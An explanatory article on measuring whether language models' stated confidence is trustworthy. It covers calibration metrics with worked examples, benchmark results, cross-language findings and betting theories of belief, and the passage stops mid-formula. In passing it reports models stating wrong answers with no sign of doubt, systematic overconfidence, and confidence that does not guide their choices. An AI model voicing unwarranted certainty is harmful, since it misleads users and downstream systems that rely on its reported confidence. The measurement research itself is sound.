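# Checking whether AI systems' stated confidence can be trusted, through bets, self-prediction and calibration

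## What is being checked when an AI system says how sure it is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can state how confident they are in an answer when asked. A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives of being right, in numbers or words, such as "90%" or "very likely". Researchers can test it by comparing it with how often the answers are right. They can also let the model bet on an answer or decline to give one, or ask it to predict its own answers in advance. Much of the method comes from older work in psychology, where experimenters used confidence ratings and bets to study how well people can judge their own knowledge.

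People and software already act on these statements. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess and regulate their own processing, describes a clinical system that may need to output "I don't know" when it lacks key information about a patient, so that the case goes to a clinician. Sometimes software uses the confidence without a person reading it. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes software pipelines that rely on confidence estimates to allocate resources or switch to a fallback. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, also have to recognize what they do not know and when to verify information, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

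### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model might put 0.70 on "Canberra", 0.25 on "Sydney" and the rest on other tokens. A program that always picks the most probable token will answer Canberra every time, while one that draws at random according to the probabilities will answer Sydney about one time in four.

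These probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. In post-training, they refine its behaviour, for instance by favouring the kinds of reply that people prefer. Pretraining rewards likely text, which is not always true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer was in the same bare format, with no indication that it was a guess.

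### Three ways of reading confidence

The simplest way to find out how sure an AI system is of an answer is to ask it. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) first prompt the model for only the answer, then prompt it again for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that this answer is correct. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9.

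A model may also hedge within its answer, with a word like "probably". Turning that word into a number takes another step, because readers disagree about what it means. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross had native speakers of seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence that each hedging phrase conveyed, and used the whole range instead of a single figure.

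Another approach measures confidence from the probabilities behind the answer instead of asking the model how sure it is. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question the model puts 0.56 on the letter A, 0.24 on B, C and D together, and the remaining 0.20 on tokens that are not options. Dividing 0.56 by the 0.80 total for the four options gives A a confidence of 0.70.

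Longer answers are more awkward. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the standard calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. Three tokens at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.68. Since an extra token can never raise the product, a long answer tends to look doubtful merely for being long. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead, a kind of average per token, which comes to 0.88 in the same case. Both figures describe a string of words. "Canberra" and "The city of Canberra" are the same answer to the question, and a model will usually give them different probabilities. There is a practical obstacle too: most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities to outsiders, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

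Sampling gets around that obstacle. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with random draws switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. In the worked example in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer turns up in 6 runs out of 10, so the confidence is 0.6. This takes ten runs instead of one, and the researcher needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers count as the same. For the three birthdays above, the method gives one third, the lowest score possible with three runs, which rightly signals doubt. But if DeepSeek-V3 had answered 1 January all three times, it would have scored a perfect 1 with the wrong date. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares sampling with Koriat's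 theory that people feel sure of an answer when the candidates that come to mind agree.

Three measures of a model's confidence in the same answer can differ without any of them being recorded wrongly. A model might state 90% confidence, assign a probability of 0.68 to the words of its answer, and repeat that answer in 6 runs out of 10. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that different ways of eliciting confidence do not measure the same thing.

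One popular technique, P(True), has features of both token probabilities and stated confidence. The model first gives an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the researcher records the probability of the token "True". Steyvers and Peters group it with token probabilities, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) groups it with stated confidence. Both groupings are reasonable, because the number is a token probability, but the token comes from a verdict on the answer rather than from the answer itself.

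### The answer and the judgement about the answer

P(True) mixes two levels of judgement that psychologists distinguish. A first-order, or type 1, judgement is about the world, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A second-order, or type 2, judgement is about the answer, such as "I am 90% sure of that". A person can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a weak student may know exactly which of their answers were guesses, while a strong student may have no idea.

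An invented set of results makes the difference concrete. A model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states a confidence of 90%, and it gets 45 of those right. On the other 40 it states 60%, and it gets 20 right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, sort such results into four cells, with names that psychologists borrowed from the study of signal detection:

| | Stated 90% | Stated 60% | Total |
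|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 (type 2 hits) | 20 (type 2 misses) | 65 |
| Wrong | 15 (type 2 false alarms) | 20 (type 2 correct rejections) | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The first-order result is the 65 in the last column, the score an ordinary exam would give. The second-order result is how the right and wrong answers are distributed across the two confidence columns, which could be quite different for another model that also scored 65. Here the model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and on 50% of those it gives with 60% confidence. It is overconfident at both levels, and calibration scores measure by how much. Its more confident answers are still right more often, and measures of discrimination quantify that difference.

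A second-order judgement is about the answer, but the system may or may not compute it separately from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe two possibilities, drawn from research on human and animal decisions. Confidence may be a plain readout of the signal that selected the answer, which in a language model means the token probabilities, or it may come from a distinct evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. After a mistake, a system with a distinct evaluation can flag the answer it has just given as probably wrong, which a plain readout cannot do. Steyvers and Peters wrote in 2025 that language models may not form a separate evaluation unless a prompt asks for one or developers build it in.

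### Why a stated number needs a second check

A model produces its statements of confidence the same way it produces any other text. Its training text is full of people writing "I'm sure" and "I think". It could learn where such phrases usually occur without learning to match them to how likely its answers are to be right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports results that suggest this kind of imitation. Xia and colleagues searched the training data of several open models for the documents that most influenced the models' stated confidence. They warn that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

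Post-training can push in the same direction. Steyvers and Peters suggest that the human preferences used in it are biased against replies that express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

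Stated confidence can be accurate even if a model learned to express it by imitation, since weather forecasters also had to learn to say "70% chance of rain". Imitation also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found that its internal activity just after an answer carries information about the confidence it is about to state, beyond what the token probabilities contain. Knowing where the number comes from doesn't show whether it can be trusted, so it has to be compared with other evidence.

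### Wagers, abstentions and self-predictions

Part of that evidence can come from choices, such as wagers. In a wager, someone stakes something on their own answer, winning if it is right and losing the stake if it is wrong. If two friends argue over the year a film came out and one of them bets £10 on 1994, the bet adds evidence to "I'm pretty sure", because being wrong now costs money. How much a bet reveals about a degree of belief depends on its terms and on how the bettor feels about losing.

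Abstention means declining to give an answer, usually for a payoff of zero. For example, a student who is unsure may leave a question blank on an exam that deducts marks for errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score models the same way in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with one point for a right answer, a stated penalty for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Without the penalty, abstaining could never score better than guessing, so a model's choice to answer would not indicate how confident it was.

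Self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own answer, of some property of that answer, or of whether the answer will be right. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests this by describing a hypothetical prompt to a model, asking it to predict a property of its response, and comparing the prediction with its actual response when given that prompt.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the system is right as often as it says is a question about accuracy, which we can answer with evidence like the table above. We need only the model's numbers and the correct answers, not an account of how the model arrived at those numbers.

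The table cannot show whether the system acts on the same estimate that it reports, because it contains no choices. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own performance, from control, which is using that assessment to decide what to do next. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction to language models and note that a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on that information.

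Researchers can also check whether the report draws on privileged access, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) defines as information about a model's own internal state that the model has and an outside observer does not. Accuracy alone doesn't establish privileged access, because an observer with enough past results might forecast the model's successes just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore requires a model to report on itself better than another model can with the same external information.

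A model's stated confidence can be accurate without guiding its choices or showing privileged access, as in this invented case. A garden centre uses a model to tell customers whether a houseplant is poisonous to cats. The model states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80 of 100 questions right, so its reports are accurate. The shop then introduces a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "ask a vet". If the model's 80% figure is right, answering all 100 questions should earn 80 points and lose 180, while saying "ask a vet" every time would score zero. The model still answers all 100, so its reports are accurate but it does not act on them. The reports also give no sign of privileged access, because a shop assistant who knew only that the model was right 80% of the time last month could have written "80%" beside every answer.

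A second model states 99% confidence for some plants and 50% for others, and it answers only for the first group. Its choices fit its reports perfectly. But when the shop makes it answer for every plant, it is right half the time in both groups, and the customers with cats would have been better off with the earlier model, whose choices did not follow its stated confidence. A third model might state figures that are always 20 points too high but that rise and fall with something in its internal processing that no outsider could work out from its past answers. That model would have privileged access and poor calibration, and it might still answer every question whatever the penalty.

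## How calibration is measured in language models

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low it is overall. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, describe an extreme case of good discrimination with poor calibration, in which a participant states 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. This participant discriminates perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. Some scores measure only one of the two properties, and others mix them.

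### Scoring a hundred answers

The hypothetical model from earlier answered 100 questions. It stated 90% confidence on 60 of them and got 45 right, and it stated 60% on the other 40 and got 20 right.

A reliability diagram plots such results. The horizontal axis is stated confidence, the vertical axis is the share of answers that were right, and perfect calibration is the diagonal on which the two are equal. This model's two points, (90%, 75%) and (60%, 50%), both lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident.

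Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, so the stated confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, a variant, squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so that large gaps count for more. Here it is 0.132.

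The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between that outcome and the stated probability. At 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the 100 answers add up to 23.0, so the score is 0.230. Lower is better, and a model that always stated 50% would get 0.25.

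If we group the answers by stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and success rate, 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0175. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 65%, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and depends only on how often the model is right. Nearly all of the 0.230 therefore comes from the model's accuracy, because reliability and resolution, the two parts that concern its confidence, almost cancel.

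The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Each answer's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. That is 0.105 for a right answer at 90% and 2.303 for a wrong one, and the average over the 100 answers is 0.678. A single wrong answer at 100% would make the average infinite, whereas the Brier score for that answer would be 1. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds.

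AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones form 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs, the wrong one does in 300, and 1,075 are ties, AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

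Suppose another model also gets 65 of the 100 questions right but states 65% every time. Its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is 0.2275 and its log score 0.647, both slightly better than the first model's. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, so its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone with time to check 40 answers could find 20 of the first model's 35 errors by checking its less confident answers, but would have to pick the second model's answers at random and would find about 14 errors.

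### Repairing calibration from outside

The first model's overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses the temperature using held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training, and then applies it to new questions.

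The same correction works on a single stated probability. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. The 60% answers go from odds of 1.5 to 1 to about 1.22 to 1, or 55%. The invented model now looks like this beside the one that always states 65%:

| | Original | Always 65% | Original, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
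| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.2275 | 0.2135 |
| Log score | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.617 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The temperature correction doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values and the correction preserves that order. No temperature could raise the AUROC of the model that always states 65%, since it gives every answer the same confidence.

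Temperature scaling can, however, change how questions rank by confidence when the confidence is the probability of the top option among several. For example, a model might put 0.64 on one option and 0.36 on another, and on a different question put 0.67 on one option and 0.11 on each of three others. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.57 and the second to 0.45, so the first question now ranks higher. AUROC can therefore change slightly, even though the model's chosen answers stay the same.

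*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that temperature scaling only supplies calibration from outside the model. I can't see why it should matter where the correction comes from to someone who only wants dependable numbers, as long as new questions resemble the held-out ones used to fit it.

 The origin does matter to anyone using good calibration as evidence that a model knows itself, because the developer may have put it there.

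### What a good score can hide

Calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on half its answers and 90% on the other half, and is right 75% of the time on each half. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its calibration error is 0.15. With one wide bin for everything above 50%, the average confidence and the share right are both 75%, so the error is zero. Narrow bins can show an error even when the model is perfectly calibrated, because they may hold very few answers. If a bin holds two answers at 75%, the share right can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so the gap will be at least 25 points. Terranova and colleagues found jagged curves at moderate confidence in their reliability diagrams for German, Hindi and Chinese, and attributed the jumps largely to bins with very few answers.

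Some models use so few confidence values that there is little to bin. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had models judge whether students had shown that they understood a point in high-school mathematics, based on conversations with a chatbot at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. There were 2,100 such judgements, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of three expert raters. Three small models also stated the probability that their judgement was correct:

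| Model | Distinct confidence values | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.042 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.073 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.097 | 0.678 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 89.5% of the time and stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. Its calibration error of 0.097 mostly reflects its accuracy, since always stating exactly 100% would have given it an error of 0.105. Using more distinct confidence values doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will better separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 nano used almost three times as many values as Claude Haiku 4.5 but separated them less well.

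The difference mattered when Burleigh simulated a system that accepts a small model's judgement if its confidence is high and otherwise sends the case to a larger model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a confidence threshold of 77%, the system sent only 7% of the judgements to Claude Opus 4.6. This cut the cost by 76% compared with using the larger model for every judgement, with no statistically detectable loss of agreement with the human raters. The Gemini version did lose agreement, because the small model's confidence was not very informative. GPT-5.4 nano tended to be underconfident, so its system sent 47% of the judgements to the larger model and saved less money.

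Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.051 where the three raters agreed and 0.209 where they split two to one. Its error for all the judgements together was 0.042, lower than either, which can only happen if the model was underconfident on some judgements and overconfident on others in the same bin. The answer key is doubtful on the split cases, as Burleigh points out, so some of the apparent miscalibration there may be reasonable disagreement with a bare majority.

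One weakness of AUROC is that it depends on the mix of questions. A model might get 48 of 50 easy sums right but only 10 of 50 obscure dates, while stating 95% confidence for every sum and 30% for every date. Its AUROC would be 0.89 overall, which sounds excellent, but 0.5 within the sums and within the dates. Its confidence only distinguishes sums from dates, which an outsider could do too. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of privileged access unless the questions are of similar difficulty.

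All these scores require knowing which answers are right. That is simple with multiple choice, but a free-form answer needs a judge, which is usually another language model. Terranova and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge free-form answers and ran it three times to check its consistency. Its verdicts matched 97% of the time. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and its mistakes then look like miscalibration in the tested model. If a judge rejects one in ten correct answers, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% will seem to be right 81% of the time.

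Calibration tests also need a rule for scoring refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. In its test, however, most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those were over copyright, which is unrelated to the model's confidence.

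Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. One side wins and the other loses, so the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57.1% by the end. If the two estimates in a debate add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high, but this method can't show which.

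### Separating confidence from skill

Even when two models take the same test, the one that is better at the task has an advantage in discrimination. Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose the task is to tell whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. Each sentence produces an internal signal, and the model answers "written" when the signal is above some cut-off. The signals for spoken and written sentences form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves are far apart, answers based on signals far from the cut-off are almost always right, and most errors fall near it, where they are easy to recognize as doubtful. If the curves overlap heavily, even answers based on signals fairly far from the cut-off are often wrong, so the model can't reliably tell its errors from its correct answers, however well it knows its own signals.

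The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It is calculated from the hit rate, which here is the share of written sentences that the model calls written, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of spoken sentences that it calls written.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% falls about 1 standard deviation above the middle and a false-alarm rate of 16% falls about 1 below, so d′ is about 2.

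Meta-d′ uses the confidence ratings instead. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who used all the available information when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings that the researcher actually observed. Because the two quantities have the same unit, dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information used to choose the answers. A ratio of 0.7 means that they are only as informative as those of an ideal observer whose d′ is 30% lower. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the answer but before the rating.

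Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use this measure, or alternatives that make fewer assumptions, whenever they compare how well AI systems discriminate. They tried it on three models with three two-choice tasks: whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, rating its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios were:

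| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The last row shows the effect of the correction. GPT-5 was much better than DeepSeek at spotting a missing "the", with a d′ of 2.84 against 1.26. Its meta-d′ was also much higher, at 2.35 against 0.89, which on its own would suggest that it was far better at recognizing its mistakes. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives efficiencies of 0.83 and 0.71, which are much closer, and Servajean and Servajean could not say with confidence that a difference of that size matters in practice. Mistral's efficiency varied with the task, so a ratio measured on one kind of question may not apply to another.

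The M-ratio is reliable only if the bell curves describe the decision reasonably well, and Servajean and Servajean note recent work that questions whether it is independent of skill and of general overconfidence. Its standard form also requires a two-choice task, while most people ask chatbots open questions. The M-ratio excludes calibration by design, so a model with an M-ratio of 1 could still state confidence levels that are far too high.

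### Changing the risk of an answer

In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean gave the models the same three tasks without asking for confidence ratings. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A sensible decision-maker would then want stronger evidence before giving that answer, which in signal detection terms means moving the cut-off.

GPT-5 moved its cut-off in the right direction every time. On the missing-"the" task, its cut-off was −0.03 with no warning (0 is neutral), −1.43 when it was warned that the first answer was risky, and 0.77 when it was warned about the second. DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved theirs in the right direction too, but by less. A warning about the first answer had no significant effect on DeepSeek in the missing-"the" task, and a warning about the second had no significant effect on Mistral in the speech-or-writing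 task.

A model could also avoid the risky answer by switching to the safe one at random, however strong the evidence. That would lower d′, because the model would give up good answers along with doubtful ones. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ showed no clear practical change, which suggests that the models mostly gave up the doubtful answers first. GPT-5's largest shift is harder to interpret because its d′ on that task changed by 41% between the two conditions. The models never stated their confidence in these trials, so the results show sensitivity to risk but not whether the models' choices would have matched the confidence they reported. Experiments with explicit payoffs test this more directly.

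### Early findings, 2022 to 2025

Much of the method was developed on models that are now several generations old. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which a model judges its own answer. According to Prasad and Nguyen, that work found that pretrained models' token probabilities matched fairly well how often the models were right. Later studies found that calibration got worse after post-training on human feedback. One explanation, which Terranova and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues, is that the reward models used to grade replies during this training tend to give higher scores to replies that express high confidence.

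Tian and colleagues also found that asking models to state their confidence was a partial remedy. On factual questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. In 2024 Xiong and colleagues compared ways of phrasing the request and found modest gains but persistent overconfidence. Burleigh gives their AUROC figures as 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance, and 0.627 for GPT-4. In 2025 Tao and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.7 for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Qwen3-235B. The two groups used different questions, so part of the improvement may come from the tests.

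### How well calibrated current models are

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, tests 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some are calculations or puzzles about physical objects. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

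ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, which is what a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse. This sounds damning, but a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove poor calibration. The guesser is perfectly calibrated, and its whole score is the uncertainty term, 0.25 × 0.75. The invented model that always states 65% is perfectly calibrated too and gets 0.2275, because uncertainty is greatest when a model is right about half the time. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the verdict is safe. Uncertainty can never exceed 0.25, so with a score of 0.367 its reliability term must be at least 0.117, equivalent to an RMS calibration error of about 34 points.

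More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 at its high one. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Some of the best models' remaining errors came from underconfidence. On the "unknowable" questions, they tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often. Either the models had relevant knowledge that their stated confidence didn't reflect, or the answer options contained clues that it didn't account for.

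The longest public list of calibration errors is Scale Labs' leaderboard for a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The test has 2,500 expert-level questions, about three quarters of them without answer options. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answer against the key. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically got less than 10% right, with RMS calibration errors above 80 points. By late 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right, with an error of 39 points. Results from earlier that year include errors of 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7, 50 for Muse Spark and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

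How much of that fall is better calibration? A model that always stated 100% would have an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so its error would shrink as it learned more, even if it never expressed a doubt. Some entries from the leaderboard can be set against that figure:

| Accuracy (%) | Reported calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 54.80 | 39 | 45 |
| 46.50 | 20 | 54 |
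| 46.44 | 51 | 54 |
| 20.32 | 34 | 80 |
| 2.72 | 89 | 97 |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but one has an error of 20 and the other has an error barely lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. The most accurate model's error is also close to what constant certainty would give. A model that gets only a fifth of the questions right has a lower error than the most accurate one, so a model can be well calibrated on hard questions without being very accurate. The problem is greater with the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers about 80% of HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, and at that accuracy even a model that always claimed certainty would have an error of only about 20.

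The way the test was built also makes models look overconfident. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. For example, a model that states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right has a calibration error of 0. If someone removes 60 of the questions it got right, it is right on only 20 of the remaining 40, and its calibration error rises to 30 points even though the model hasn't changed. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but the same questions may mislead them too. Calibration errors on this test are therefore a poor guide to how far off a chatbot's "90%" is in everyday use.

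A model's forecasts can discriminate between problems it will solve and problems it won't, even when the problems have no known answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.714 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of which open mathematical conjectures it would resolve.

### Calibration across languages

Most of these results are for English. Terranova and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence in seven languages, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, hedging phrases such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. Models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes gave their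 chosen answer less than 25%, even though the most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance.

Asking for confidence also seemed to affect the quantity being measured. When the prompt asked only for a letter, the token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.11. When it also asked for a hedging phrase and gave examples, their error for the same letters rose to 0.28. Further training to follow instructions made token probabilities and sampling better at discrimination but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words and numbers.

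Token probabilities lost their advantage when models gave free-form answers. In a smaller test with five models and no answer options, token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.537, against 0.490 for hedging phrases. Both figures are very poor, and both methods had an AUROC of around 0.56. The models got only about a quarter of these questions right. Some questions may have been unfair, since an item that begins "Which of the following" is hard to answer without the options.

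Models had the best average scores in English on every measure, although their lead over French in calibration was not statistically significant. Models also know more in English, which could have explained the whole difference. Terranova and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for accuracy, and language still predicted calibration error.

Readers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. GPT-5 mini wrote hedging phrases at matching levels of certainty in each language, and native speakers rated how much certainty they conveyed. Averaged over all levels, the Italian phrases conveyed between 47% and 69%, and the Japanese ones between 34% and 60%. Japanese readers gave lower figures even to phrases meant to express high certainty. The phrases were not translations of each other, so the wording may account for some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a model whose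 hedges are well calibrated for Italian readers could mislead Japanese readers if its developer converted both sets of phrases to the same numbers.

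## How a bet can reveal a degree of confidence

Readers may disagree about what "very likely" means, but the terms of a bet are the same for everyone. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who will pay at most 70p for it is probably about 70% sure that Canberra is the capital.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, built theories of probability on this idea in the 1920s and 1930s. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, quotes Ramsey's view that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, took the odds at which a person will bet as the measure. If U stands for how much the person values something, the idea becomes a formula:

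degree of belief = [U(ticket) − U(nothing)] / [U(£1) − U(nothing)]

A ticket pays £1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who values it at 70p believes to degree 0.70 that it will pay out. De Finetti showed why such prices should obey the laws of probability. A person who pays 60p for this ticket, and 60p for another that pays £1 if the capital is anywhere else, spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1.

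### Beliefs, desires and circumstances

The main philosophical objection is that betting depends on more than belief. In 2007 Eriksson and Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other. The monk has degrees of belief but no betting prices, so the two can't be the same thing. In more ordinary cases, two people may be equally sure of an answer, but one of them may turn down the bet because the rent is due or because they think gambling is wrong.

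Offering someone a bet can change the confidence it is meant to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's confidence in something may differ from their confidence that it would be so if they bet on it. For example, someone may be 90% sure of sleeping well tonight, but much less sure of sleeping well with £1,000 at stake. Even when a bet can't affect the fact in question, such as which city is the capital of Australia, it may make the bettor think again, and the choice then reflects their new confidence.

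Elliott accepts that the monk example refutes any theory that reduces beliefs to a person's current preferences, and agrees that the formula is a poor definition of belief. But nearly every formal theory of decision keeps some version of the formula, and Elliott argues that it captures something fundamental about how belief relates to preference. That is enough for testing a stated confidence, because the tester needs only a choice that varies with confidence in a known way when everything else stays fixed, not a definition of belief.

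The monk example is a more practical concern with language models than with people. A researcher can pay people money they want, but can only tell a model in the prompt that right answers earn points. The model's choices are evidence of its confidence only if it treats earning those points as its goal.

### When to answer and when to decline

The simplest bet offers a choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

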